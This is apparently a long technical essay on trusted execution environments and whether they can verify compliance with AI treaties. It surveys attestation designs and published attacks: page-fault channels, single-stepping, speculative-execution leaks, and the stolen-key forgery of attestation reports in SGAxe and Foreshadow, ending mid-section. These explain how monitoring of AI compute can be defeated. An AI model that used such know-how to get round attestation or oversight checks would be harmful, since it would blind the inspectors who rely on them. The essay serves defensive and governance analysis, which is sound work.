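# The security record of trusted execution environments and what it means for verifying AI treaties

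## What a trusted execution environment promises and what a treaty would ask of it

A trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, is a protected area of a computer processor. Software inside it can work on data that the machine's owner should be unable to read or change, and the processor can send an outsider a signed report on which software the enclave started with. Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia all offer versions of this. Most customers are companies that rent computers in the cloud and want to keep their data from the provider's staff, or from an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems. The industry calls this confidential computing.

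People who study possible AI treaties want the same feature for another purpose. A treaty might limit which AI models a state may train or run, and the other parties would want to check compliance. They could learn little about what a data centre's chips compute by observing it from outside, and no state is likely to let a rival examine its most valuable models. A chip that accurately reported what it ran without revealing the details would help with both problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested enclaves as a way for states to evaluate each other's models without either side seeing the other's secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, listed security features inside AI chips as one of six layers of verification, along with others such as external sensors and whistleblower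 programmes.

Under a treaty, inspectors would rely on chips that the host state owns and keeps in its own building, while checking that same state's declarations. This is more awkward than in the cloud, where the owner is a company with contracts and a reputation to lose. Researchers have broken every product family described below, so the exact guarantees of each one matter.

### The working parts

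The first part is isolation. The owner of an ordinary cloud server runs a program called a hypervisor, which creates virtual machines (each behaves like a separate computer) and divides memory and processor time among them. A hypervisor can normally read everything its virtual machines do. To prevent this, chip designers add a check to memory accesses. The white paper on AMD's current design (AMD, 2020) describes a table that records who owns each four-kilobyte page of memory, and the hardware blocks any write by a party that does not own the page. The hypervisor can still assign pages, but the virtual machine must accept each new one before using it. If the hypervisor secretly swaps one page for another, the virtual machine gets an error instead of the wrong data.

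These checks work inside the processor, but most of the memory sits on separate chips connected to it by wires. The processor therefore encrypts data on the way out and decrypts it on the way back, using a random key that software cannot read. AMD and Intel give each protected virtual machine its own key. The owner can still see which memory pages the virtual machine accesses, and when. This is an example of a side channel, an indirect route by which information escapes, such as timing, power use or access patterns.

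Encryption hides data but does not stop an attacker from damaging it. An attacker who cannot read a page can still overwrite it with junk, or save the encrypted page and restore it later so that the software reads an out-of-date value. Protection against this second attack, called replay, is known as freshness. AMD's stated principle is that a virtual machine reading a private page must get the value it last wrote, or an error. Intel's white paper of September 2020 describes a design that attaches a 28-bit keyed checksum to each line of memory. The checksum detects altered data, but an old line restored with its old checksum still passes, and Intel acknowledges that the design does not defend against physical replay.

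Next, the processor measures the enclave as it starts by computing a cryptographic hash of its initial contents, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of them changes. AMD's measurement also covers each page's location in memory. Intel's version has extra registers for code and data loaded later. The processor updates a register by hashing each new item together with the register's previous value, so software can add to the record but cannot erase earlier entries.

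Attestation lets a remote party check the measurement. The chip produces a report containing the measurement, the chip's firmware versions and a small block of data chosen by the software in the enclave, and signs the report with a secret attestation key. In a presentation on the process, AMD says the remote party, not the chip, decides whether the software is acceptable by comparing the measurement with the expected one.

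A signature alone doesn't show whose key made it, so a certificate chain links the key to the chip's manufacturer. In AMD's design, the chip derives a signing key from a secret fused into it at the factory and the version numbers of its firmware and microcode (the updatable low-level code inside a processor). The key is unique to that chip at that version, and a chip on old firmware cannot compute the key for newer firmware. AMD then certifies the key. Intel's process has more steps, starting with a report from the processor that only the same machine can check. A separate enclave, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it so that others can verify it, and another enclave supplied by Intel certifies the quoting enclave's key. Intel publishes certificates for this last step, along with lists of the ones it has revoked.

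All of this depends on the root of trust, which consists of fused secrets and unchangeable start-up code. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the enclave to be secure, from the silicon to the firmware to the software inside. Every chain ends with a company that inspectors must trust to certify only keys in genuine chips.

### The products

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protect a single application, which programmers usually had to write specifically for SGX. Arm's TrustZone divides a processor into a "normal world" and a "secure world", and the hardware prevents the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory. Later products protect a whole virtual computer with its own operating system, called a confidential virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into it with few changes.

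AMD built its version in three steps. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), introduced in 2016, encrypts memory. SEV-ES followed in 2017 and also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers whenever control passes back to the hypervisor. AMD designed both for a hypervisor that is "benign but vulnerable", meaning one that might contain bugs but is not designed to attack its guests. Only the third version, SEV-SNP, is designed for a malicious hypervisor and protects the integrity of memory. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* dates its arrival to the server processors of 2021. By AMD's own description, the first two generations are close to irrelevant for a treaty, because a host state that meant to cheat would not run a benign hypervisor.

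Intel's counterpart is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). A module signed by Intel sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine and carries out the sensitive operations. An SGX enclave, called the quoting enclave, signs TDX reports, so a flaw that exposes secrets in SGX can undermine those reports even if TDX itself has no flaw.

Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), for which the relevant product is Nvidia's confidential computing mode, introduced with the Hopper generation and continued in Blackwell. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), it works only alongside a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU's firmware and obtains the GPU's attestation report. Programs may run on the GPU only after that report passes verification. Data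 then travels encrypted between the CPU and the GPU. The memory inside the GPU is not encrypted. Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge* that access controls protect it instead, which is why computation on a Blackwell GPU runs at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode.

Attestation is harder when many GPUs are linked. Hopper systems pass data between GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell systems encrypt it. But Yin and Wang found that the owner of an eight-GPU Blackwell server still runs the software that controls the switches between GPUs, and that a customer's attestation evidence covers neither that software nor the routing it sets up. Nvidia advertises confidential computing across an entire Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but the abstract of a talk on Nvidia's attestation at the CC Summit (2026) still lists attesting so many parts as one system among the challenges.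 Outsiders can inspect Nvidia's kernel drivers and some of its attestation tools, which the company has published. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the GPU mode, reports that most of the other components remain closed.

### One declaration, from data centre to inspectors

Suppose a host state declares that a server runs only one approved model. The server has several Nvidia GPUs and a CPU running a confidential virtual machine. The host has an opportunity to cheat at each stage between that declaration and the inspectors' verdict.

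1. The manufacturer places a secret in each chip and certifies it. A host with influence over the manufacturer might obtain copies of the secrets, or certificates for keys that sit in no chip. It may also have had the chips in its own laboratories for years before the treaty began.

2. Both sides agree on a program that loads the approved model and no other, and they work out the measurement it should produce. Here the host can exploit whatever the measurement leaves out. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found vulnerabilities of just this sort: settings and start-up arguments that alter how the software behaves without altering its fingerprint. If nobody can rebuild the program from its published source code, the inspectors also cannot tell whether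 the measured program is the one they reviewed.

3. The host's hypervisor starts the virtual machine and assigns the GPUs. A wrong program would show up in the measurement. The hypervisor keeps control of scheduling, interrupts and memory, however, and from that position the host can watch side channels. It may also be able to lower the processor's voltage until it miscalculates, a technique called fault injection.

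4. The program loads the model. Model weights do not belong in the initial image, which on AMD machines starts out unencrypted, so the program has to hash the weights itself and put the result in the report. The inspectors can believe that hash only as far as they believe the program. Gloria Z adds that a careless hashing scheme could let two quite different models share one fingerprint. The GPUs enter the chain here as well, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the present arrangement, in which a remote party verifies the CPU's report and the GPU's together.

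5. The inspectors send a random number, which the report must contain so that the host cannot present an old one. They check the signature, the certificates, the firmware versions and the measurements. A host with a copied attestation key can skip every earlier stage and write whatever report it likes. Without any stolen key, it could pass the random number to a compliant machine somewhere else and return that machine's honest report, unless the inspectors know which chip belongs in which server.

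6. The server carries on after the check. If the operating system inside the enclave has a flaw, an attacker may replace the approved program while the launch measurement stays the same. Altering memory from outside can have a similar effect. The host can also just stop the enclave. No vendor promises that an enclave will keep running, so a server might give a flawless report at noon and be doing something else by one o'clock.

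### Accurate, rule-following and complete

That last possibility needs no attack on the chip, and it belongs to a different problem from the others. Baker and colleagues divide verification by the ways a declaration can fail. It can be false, as when the host names one model and runs another. It can be true but describe a breach, such as the use of a model that never received a required approval. Or it can leave out some of the work done on declared chips, or a whole data centre.

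An attestation report is directly relevant to the first failure because it identifies the software that started. It can help with the second if the software enforces a rule, or runs the inspectors' tests on a model and releases only the results. It provides no evidence about work done elsewhere. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in plans to build treaty verification on commercial enclaves, because the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. The isolation that protects the approved machine also prevents it from detecting the second one. Undeclared servers send no reports at all.

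Baker and colleagues sketch a way for on-chip evidence to cover undeclared work on declared chips. The chips would be permanently unable to start without approved firmware, and the firmware would sign a certificate for every piece of work, so that a host could not simply omit one. Commercial products do not provide this, because on Nvidia's GPUs confidential mode is a setting that the owner turns on. Hidden data centres would remain a problem, and dealing with them on-chip would require tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work wherever they are.

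Attestation as sold today therefore addresses accuracy and rule-following at most, and completeness has to be established by other evidence. This limits how much a treaty can rely on enclaves, however secure they become. Baker and colleagues observe that a violator needs to get past only one part of a verification regime and will choose the weakest.

### Two different adversaries

It is easy to find claims about enclaves that go well beyond what vendors promise in their own white papers. For example, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a security guide, repeats a digital-asset custody firm's statement that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

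| What the owner does | AMD SEV-SNP (2020) | Intel TDX (2020) | Nvidia confidential mode (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the hypervisor to read or alter the enclave | Protection promised | Protection promised | Protection promised |
| Takes out the memory chips and reads them | Protection promised | Protection promised | Left to the CPU vendor for the server's main memory |
| Alters traffic on the memory bus while the machine runs | Excluded | Protection promised, except against replay of old contents | "Sophisticated" physical attacks excluded |
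| Stops the enclave or denies it processor time | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Nvidia does list "basic" physical attacks as covered, and it aims to stop interposers, small circuits placed on a connection to observe or alter its traffic, from leaking data from the memory bus. But it leaves protecting the server's main memory to the CPU vendor, so on that bus it can promise no more than AMD or Intel does. AMD also does not claim that its hardware prevents side channels through processor structures such as caches, and it advises programmers to write sensitive code with that in mind.

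AMD excludes attacks on a live memory bus because, it says, they are complex and need considerable local access and resources. That is a fair judgement for a cloud provider worried about a dishonest technician, and locked cages and cameras deal with much of the remaining risk. But when researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham reported an attack on SEV-SNP that required physical access to the motherboard, AMD replied in its bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation, because the attack fell outside the published threat model.

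A host state has the access and resources that AMD considered unlikely. It owns the building and employs the guards. It can spend as long as it likes on one chip, destroy a few hundred in the process, and keep what it learns secret. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to subvert an agreement will come from well-resourced states, and they warn that existing AI chips may not withstand them. Baker and colleagues also worry about suppliers, especially in an agreement between the United States and China, where one side may have designed or manufactured the chips that the other must trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a survey of designs for treaty hardware, says that enclave-based checks are quick to deploy and sees a role for them while more trustworthy hardware is being developed, but judges them probably insecure against sophisticated actors with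 unrestricted physical access.

### What a break would cost the inspectors

The change of adversary also changes which failures matter. A cloud customer's greatest fear is that the provider will read its data. Under a treaty, the model in the enclave usually belongs to the host state, which could read it anyway, so a flaw that reveals the weights to the host does not harm the inspectors. The inspectors have fewer secrets to protect, chiefly the keys that sign reports and the questions in any hidden test, which the host could use to prepare its model.

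For treaty verifiers, loss of integrity is far more serious than loss of confidentiality. If the host can alter the program or its data after the measurement, the report is still genuine and correctly signed, but it no longer describes the software doing the work. A cloud customer would rate an attack as mild if it changed a value without revealing anything, but that might be all a host needs to switch off a monitoring routine.

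To exploit a broken enclave, the host must attack each machine it wants to misuse, perhaps with equipment that a visiting inspector could find, but anyone with a copy of an attestation key can sign a report for any software without having the chip. The damage depends on where the key sits in the certificate chain. A key from a single AMD chip can sign reports only for that chip at one firmware version, so if the inspectors keep a register of chips, the host can fake reports for only one place in one rack. A firmware update changes that key but not the fused secret it is derived from, so theft of the secret would do more lasting damage. A manufacturer's certifying key could be used to certify any number of chips, including ones that do not exist.

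Vendors can revoke a stolen key once they know about the theft, but a host state would have every reason to conceal it. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that treaty hardware need not be tamper-proof, only tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can detect, as with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. That is easier to achieve than a chip no state can open. But a report signed with a copied key passes every mathematical check that a genuine one passes, so inspectors would have to get evidence of tampering from the chip, the enclosure around it, or the people who work there.

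## Watching an enclave through page tables, interrupts and single-stepping

The hardware stops a server's owner from reading an enclave's memory, but the owner's operating system or hypervisor still decides which memory the enclave gets and when it runs. This is deliberate. Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues explain in *Telling Your Secrets Without Page Faults* (2017) that something has to share out memory and processor time, and that leaving this job to the operating system protects the machine from misbehaving or buggy enclaves. For example, an enclave that could refuse every interrupt could occupy a processor indefinitely.

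With Intel's SGX, the operating system manages memory through page tables, which map the virtual addresses programs use to the physical location of each 4,096-byte page. The processor checks enclave pages itself, so the operating system cannot substitute one for another, but it can still mark a page as unavailable. The enclave's next use of that page causes a page fault, in which the processor saves and clears the enclave's registers and transfers control to the operating system. Page faults are routine on any computer, for example when the operating system has moved a page to disk and must fetch it. For enclaves, the processor withholds the last 12 bits of the address, so the operating system can identify the page the enclave tried to use but not the byte.

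### Reading a book from page faults

Page numbers reveal a great deal. In *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), Xu, Cui and Peinado give the simple example of a program that greets men with one function and women with another. If the two functions are on different pages, a page fault reveals the user's sex to the machine's owner without any decryption.

For the full attack, the researchers first ran a copy of the program outside any enclave, where they could see complete addresses. They looked for places where the program's path depended on its data, and noted which pages each path visited. Many functions share a page, so a single page number was often ambiguous, but a sequence of two or three usually identified the function. They then started the program inside an enclave and withdrew access to the pages they had noted. At each page fault, the operating system recorded the page, restored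 access to it and withdrew access to the previous one, so that a return to the previous page would cause another fault. Finally, they matched the recorded sequence against their notes.

Xu and colleagues attacked FreeType, a widely used library that draws text on screen. Each letter has its own drawing instructions, so drawing it causes a characteristic number of page faults. They had the library draw the whole of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, nearly 40,000 words, and recovered a file identical to the original in all ten runs on each of two systems. On the faster system, the attack increased the running time from 5 seconds to 19. They also recovered most of the book from a spell checker by tracking which memory pages it visited when looking up each word. On the faster system, they got 88% of the words exactly right, with a language model helping to choose between candidates. They recovered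 outlines of pictures from an image decoder, which takes a shortcut on plain areas and so causes fewer faults there.

Both systems were research prototypes, and the tests did not run on SGX chips. But one of them, Haven, was built around SGX's published design, and the attack needed only the control over page tables that SGX leaves to the operating system.

Several research groups responded with defences that hid page faults from the operating system. Van Bulck and colleagues then showed that an attacker did not need the faults. The processor sets an "accessed" flag in a page-table entry when a program uses the page, and a "dirty" flag when it first writes to it. Operating systems read these flags to decide which pages to move to disk. The researchers confirmed that Intel processors also set them for enclaves, so a machine's owner can clear the flags, let the enclave run, and see which ones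 have changed. With this and a related method, they extracted session keys from Libgcrypt, a popular encryption library, without causing a page fault in the enclave.

Intel's newer TDX denies the hypervisor direct access to the page tables for a virtual machine's private memory. This narrows the channel but does not close it. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) still lists page-fault patterns among the effects a host can observe.

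### One instruction at a time

A page can hold hundreds of instructions, and page tables don't reveal which of them the enclave is running. The owner can get this finer detail by controlling interrupts. Every processor has a timer that returns control to the operating system at intervals, so that one program cannot hold up the rest. *SGX-step* (Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx, 2017) introduced a tool that uses this timer to stop an enclave after every instruction, a technique called single-stepping.

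*AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) explains how the tool does this even though resuming an enclave takes a varying number of processor cycles, sometimes thousands, and the next instruction may take less than one. The tool clears the "accessed" flag before resuming the enclave. The next instruction then cannot finish until the processor has set the flag again, which lengthens the page-table lookup from about 27 cycles to 666. That delay is long enough for the timer to interrupt within it over 99.9% of the time. If the timer fires too early, the flag is still clear, and the attacker discards that interrupt. The attacker can therefore count exactly how many instructions were executed.

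Suppose an enclave processes a secret key one bit at a time in a loop. Each pass takes 12 instructions if the bit is 0 and 17 if it is 1, because a 1 requires an extra step. Both paths lie on the same page, so an attacker can't distinguish them by page faults, but each pass also calls a function on another page, which marks where the pass begins. An attacker who single-steps through the loop and counts 17, 12, 17 and 17 instructions learns that the key starts 1011. The extra step lasts perhaps a nanosecond or two, which is too short to pick out from the noise in normal timing measurements, but an attacker who counts instructions can recover the bit from one run. Researchers have taken complete keys from several encryption libraries this way.

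Single-stepping also lets an attacker time each instruction. It makes other attacks more precise, including some that exploit speculative execution, in which a processor does work before it knows whether that work is needed. *SEV-Step* (2023) brought single-stepping to AMD's confidential virtual machines.

### Intel's defences and what got past them

Constable and colleagues, several of whom worked at Intel, also designed a defence for SGX called AEX-Notify. Until then, an enclave could not detect interruptions. AEX-Notify makes the processor start a small handler inside the enclave each time the enclave resumes. The handler works out and preloads the code and data the next instruction needs, so that the instruction finishes too quickly for the timer to hit reliably. It sometimes adds a random delay. It also hides whether an interrupt landed in the handler or in the program itself, so an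 attacker can no longer identify and discard the interrupts that missed. Intel added the feature to SGX, and a remote party can check through attestation that an enclave uses it.

With the defence in place, the timer still interrupted the enclave after exactly one instruction about 4% of the time in tests, and 22% under the most effective interference the designers tried. The designers argued that this was not enough for an attacker who must count a whole sequence correctly. Even at 22%, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is less than one in three million.

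Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) found in *AEX-NStep* that attackers did not need a perfect sequence. The researchers ran their own program on the same processor core as the enclave, using hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core. The two competed for resources, and a performance counter measured how much the researchers' program had to wait. A machine-learning classifier trained on these readings could tell whether an interrupt had landed in the handler, which AEX-Notify was supposed to hide. The researchers also switched off the core's caches to slow the enclave down. When the designers of AEX-Notify tried this, single-stepping success fell to 0.08% because slow memory made the timing erratic. Dutly and colleagues avoided much of this problem by sending the interrupt from their neighbouring program after the enclave had resumed.

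If a secret stayed the same, the researchers could repeat the measurement and average the counts. On instructions that take five cycles, 45% of the interrupts they correctly identified as progress were single steps. On the fastest instructions, none were. Recovering a six-letter secret took about 3.5 million interrupts and eight hours, compared with 73 interrupts and under a second on an enclave without AEX-Notify. The defence made the attack far slower, but a state that owns the machine can run the attack for that long.

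Dutly and colleagues used another method for secrets that change on every run. A common type of digital signature uses a fresh random number each time, and anyone who learns enough about those numbers can calculate the signing key. In one version of the wolfSSL library, unusually large numbers made a loop run longer, and the researchers timed their interrupts so that an extra one arrived only when this happened. After collecting 922,933 signatures in under six hours, they could recover the key with two more minutes of calculation. The demonstration targeted a rarely used type of key, and the researchers added markers to the code to stand in for a part of the attack that earlier work had already shown. SGX attestation reveals whether hyperthreading is on, so inspectors could also insist that it be off. That would make this attack harder, though Dutly and colleagues expect that attackers could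 replace individual components of it.

Intel built a different defence into TDX from the start, using the trusted module that sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The module detects interrupts that arrive after suspiciously little progress, then lets the virtual machine run a random number of further instructions before the hypervisor regains control. In *TDXdown* (2024), Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth defeated both the detection and the randomisation. They lowered the processor's frequency so that a single instruction took long enough to look like normal progress, and the module never reacted. They also found that traces in the processor's cache revealed the random number, so they could count instructions even when the protection was active.

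In its announcement on the attack, Intel called the protection a defence-in-depth feature, an extra layer beyond what the product promises, and said the findings might make it easier to exploit existing weaknesses in cryptographic software. According to heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions*, version 1.5.06 of the module fixed one of the two flaws, and Intel left the other to application developers. That version stopped every single-stepping attack known at the time. In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues then exploited a flaw in the mitigation and reached more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than before. They recovered an encryption key from 8,986 recorded runs.

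*SEV-Step* noted that AMD's design has no trusted layer between the hypervisor and the virtual machine where a defence like Intel's could go. Two years later, *Obelix* (2025) still reported no known proposal for a countermeasure to single-stepping on AMD SEV or Arm's equivalent, CCA.

### Constant-time code and AI software

The usual reply is that well-written software does not reveal secrets through its instruction counts. Constant-time code executes the same instructions and visits the same memory addresses whatever its secrets are. In the example above, the program would perform the extra step on every pass and discard the result whenever the bit was 0. Every pass would then take 17 instructions, and even perfect single-stepping would reveal only the length of the key.

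Constant-time code works well against instruction counting, and good encryption libraries already aim for it. Intel also makes programmers responsible for writing it. Schwarz and Gruss, in *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks*, object that this is lopsided, because the attacker has full control of the operating system while the defender writes an ordinary program. Code that is safe on a normal computer may leak inside an enclave. Compilers can also put back the differences that programmers removed. The source code of one older version of wolfSSL performed the same operations for every bit of a secret number, but the compiled program ran a few more instructions for some bits than for others. Someone therefore has to check the compiled program as well as the source. Even then, constant-time code doesn't protect against everything. On AMD machines,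 for example, an owner may learn secrets by watching how the encrypted memory changes (a ciphertext side channel).

Constable and colleagues note that constant-time programming is hard at scale and rare outside cryptography. Decision trees, a simple type of AI model, illustrate why. They classify an input by asking a series of questions, such as whether a patient's age exceeds 60. Each answer determines the next question, so the path through the program depends directly on the model and the input. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) attacked decision trees inside enclaves by sending queries and watching which branches the program took. On AMD machines the attack combined single-stepping with page faults, and on Intel machines it read the processor's record of its last 194 taken branches. The attack could rebuild whole trees, and all three of the popular software libraries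 the researchers examined were vulnerable.

Large language models are harder to attack in one respect, because most of their work is matrix multiplication, and the order of those operations depends on the size of the matrices rather than the numbers in them. Much of this work also happens on GPUs, which these attacks do not single-step. The software around the multiplication is more exposed. A tokeniser splits a prompt into fragments and looks each one up in a vocabulary, much as the spell checker looked up the words of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Many models also send each fragment through only a few of their sub-networks, and the choice depends on the text. Developers could hide that choice by running every sub-network every time, but this would add back the computation that the design is meant to avoid.

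A treaty could realistically require constant-time code in the small programs that handle keys, but not across a whole AI system. A leaky tokeniser would harm inspectors most if it revealed the questions in a hidden test.

### When a leak leads to a false report

Page-table attacks and single-stepping reveal information but do not change what an enclave computes. The approved program still runs and its measurement is still correct, so the host would have to use these attacks to steal a key before it could falsify a compliance report.

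The most valuable secret to steal would be the attestation key. On Intel machines, the quoting enclave that signs reports is software running on the same processor, so an owner could try to single-step it. The enclave is a small program that Intel can write with great care, and the wolfSSL result does not show that it leaks. AMD's reports come from a separate security processor, which the hypervisor's timer cannot interrupt.

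The inspectors' own program may be an easier target. It might run for months after the first attestation and sign a regular log of the models it has seen. If the host extracts the signing key, it can forge the log. Kisand and Randmets (2025), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, warn that whoever obtains a key agreed during attestation can pose as the enclave. Extracting the signing key could be much harder if the program signs rarely. Collecting the 922,933 signatures that Dutly and colleagues used would take more than a century at one signature an hour, but only 11 days at one a second. Besides choosing a constant-time library, inspectors should therefore make sure that the host cannot request signatures at will.

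### Interrupts that change what the program does

A hypervisor can also send unexpected interrupts to a virtual machine. It has to be able to send some interrupts, for instance to signal that network data has arrived. The operating system inside the virtual machine has a separate handler for each type of interrupt, and some handlers were written on the assumption that the interrupt came from inside the virtual machine. In 2024, a group at ETH Zurich published two attacks that exploit this.

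In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues used an interrupt that older programs rely on to request services from Linux. Its handler reads the request from a processor register and writes the result to the same register. If the hypervisor delivers this interrupt while another program is running, the handler overwrites a value that program was using. The researchers tracked page faults to time the interrupt so that it changed the result of a password check. This let them log in to confidential virtual machines on both AMD and Intel processors without the password.

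Their other attack, *WeSee*, applies to AMD. When a confidential virtual machine needs the hypervisor's help, a special exception starts a handler that copies the necessary data to and from memory they share. The researchers could trigger this exception when the virtual machine had made no request, and so make the handler copy data of their choice. They read a web server's encryption keys, switched off a firewall and obtained a command line with full administrator rights.

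A host could use these attacks to falsify a compliance report without stealing a key. With administrator rights inside the virtual machine, it could load a different model or edit the monitoring program's results. The launch measurement would not change, and the chip would sign the next report as usual. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the attacker changes the program's data instead of deducing it.

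The flaw is fairly simple to fix once someone has found it. Linux developers changed the affected handlers, and inspectors can require a corrected version as long as the measurement covers the operating system. But Kisand and Randmets observe that a TDX virtual machine will usually contain the Linux kernel and many ordinary programs, which makes it harder to audit than a small SGX enclave. Programmers wrote much of that code assuming that the machine underneath was trustworthy, so inspectors who approve it would have to look for other code that still relies on that assumption.

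## Leaks through speculative execution

Page faults and instruction counts expose a secret only if a program's behaviour depends on it, so careful programmers can defend against these leaks. In 2018, researchers showed that Intel processors could leak the contents of an enclave's memory directly, even if its code was well written. The cause was speculative execution, which almost every modern processor uses to run faster.

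Fetching a value from main memory can take hundreds of processor cycles. While it waits, the processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them, or works on later instructions before earlier ones finish. If some of them should not have run, it discards their results. Researchers call this discarded work transient execution. The program never sees the results, but any data the instructions loaded stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Schwarz and Gruss note that attacks that read this trace leak the data itself, not just clues about it.

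### From a forbidden read to a recovered byte

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the clearest example, an attack on SGX. Suppose an enclave holds a password that begins with K, which computers store as the number 75.

1. The attacker waits until the password is in the processor's innermost cache, or forces it there. Data in this cache is unencrypted, because the processor has to compute with it.
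2. The attacker controls the page tables, so it marks the enclave's page as absent and then tries to read the password's first byte. The read is forbidden and will end in a page fault.
3. The processor enforces this too late. Before the fault takes effect, it passes the number 75 to the attacker's next instructions, which use it to pick one of 256 slots in an array and load slot 75.
4. The processor raises the fault and discards the work. The attacker's program has no record of the number, but slot 75 is now in the cache.
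5. The attacker times a read from each slot. Slot 75 responds much faster than the others, so the byte was 75.

The attacker can copy the enclave's whole memory by repeating this for each byte, even when the enclave is not running. Constant-time code does not prevent the attack, which does not depend on what the enclave's program does.

*SgxPectre Attacks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) described an attack closely related to *Foreshadow* that exploited the processor's predictions about where a program will jump next. Programs outside the enclave shared the prediction hardware with it, so an attacker could train the processor to predict the wrong destination for a jump in the enclave. When the enclave reached that jump, the processor briefly ran other instructions from the enclave's own code, which loaded a secret and left a trace in the cache. The attack worked only if the enclave contained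 suitable instructions, but the researchers found them in most of the standard toolkits for building enclaves, including Intel's.

### Leaks after the first repairs

Intel responded with microcode that cleared caches and internal buffers when the processor switched between programs, and with new processors that lacked the known flaws. Other researchers soon got around both defenses.

CacheOut, published in January 2020, used the fill buffer, a small holding area for data on its way into or out of the innermost cache. Attackers could already read such buffers, but they had so little control over which data they got that researchers compared it to "drinking from the firehose". Intel's microcode overwrote the buffers at each switch, so CacheOut moved the enclave's data from the cache into the buffer after the overwriting. To get the right data into the cache, the attacker had the operating system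 move a chosen enclave page to ordinary memory and back, which made the processor decrypt it.

Load value injection, published two months later, worked in the opposite direction. The attacker planted a value in a buffer, and the enclave briefly computed with it before the processor detected the error. This could divert the enclave's program and expose its secrets. Intel's main remedy was for programmers to add barriers to their enclaves that stop the processor from running ahead. The discoverers' prototype of a full defence slowed enclave programs by a factor of 2 to 19.

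Intel also could not check remotely whether an enclave had these barriers. *SGAxe* explains that the newer version of Intel's attestation service warned that extra hardening might be needed on nearly every available machine, and left customers to find out whether their enclaves had it. The older version just returned "OK". Treaty inspectors could check for the barriers by examining the compiled program before approving its measurement.

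ÆPIC Leak, from August 2022, was simpler and did not involve speculation. Reading an unused part of the processor's interrupt controller returned old data that had moved between caches, including data from enclaves. The attack is relevant here because it affected Intel's newer designs, and its discoverers extracted an SGX attestation key within seconds.

A year later, Daniel Moghimi published Downfall, which exploited an instruction that collects values scattered around memory. During transient execution, the instruction could leak data that other software, including enclaves, had left in an internal register file. Intel blocked this with a microcode update but said some workloads could lose up to 50% of their speed. The slowdown depends on how heavily a program uses the instruction.

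| Attack on SGX | Published | What leaked | Main fix for chips already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SgxPectre | 2018 | Enclave memory and registers, attestation key | Microcode that keeps outsiders from steering an enclave's predictions |
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | All enclave memory, attestation key | Microcode that clears the innermost cache |
| CacheOut and SGAxe | January and June 2020 | Enclave memory, attestation key | Microcode |
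| Load value injection | March 2020 | Secrets used by the enclave | Barriers in the enclave's own code |
| ÆPIC Leak | August 2022 | Enclave memory and registers, attestation key | Microcode |
| Downfall | August 2023 | Data left in internal registers | Microcode that blocks the leak |

### Forging a report with a stolen key

Foreshadow and SGAxe matter most for a treaty because they showed every step from a memory leak to a false declaration. The researchers stole keys and used them to forge reports that remote parties accepted.

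SGX made the theft easier because the operating system already had an encrypted copy of the attestation key. Intel's enclaves have no permanent storage of their own, so they encrypt the attestation key with a second key, called the sealing key, and the operating system stores the result on disk. An attacker therefore needs only the sealing key, which the quoting enclave recreates each time it signs a report and erases immediately afterwards.

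Van Schaik and colleagues used page faults to stop Intel's quoting enclave just before it erased the key. Code that Intel had recently added to protect the enclave against load value injection gave them a convenient place to stop it. They then used CacheOut to read the memory that held the key, and on average recovered 84% of the relevant bytes correctly. The encryption method expands its key into a longer sequence whose parts depend on each other, so the researchers could correct the errors in seconds on a laptop.

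After decrypting the attestation key, van Schaik and colleagues modified the quoting enclave's published source code so that it would sign anything. They wrote a report with the measurement "This enclave should not be trusted" and sent it to Intel's attestation server, which returned "OK". They also used the key to pass off a second computer as the first, which let it pass attestation after it had been failing because of a known problem with its graphics hardware.

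The first machine had all of Intel's latest updates, and the attestation server had rated it trustworthy before the attack. Inspectors who followed Intel's advice exactly would have accepted the forged report.

### Tracing and revoking the keys

Intel had chosen a type of signature that made such forgeries hard to trace. To protect the privacy of people who used SGX on their own computers, it placed machines in groups, which Van Schaik and colleagues put at millions of processors each. Each machine had its own secret key, but in the anonymous mode a signature proved only that some member of the group had made it.

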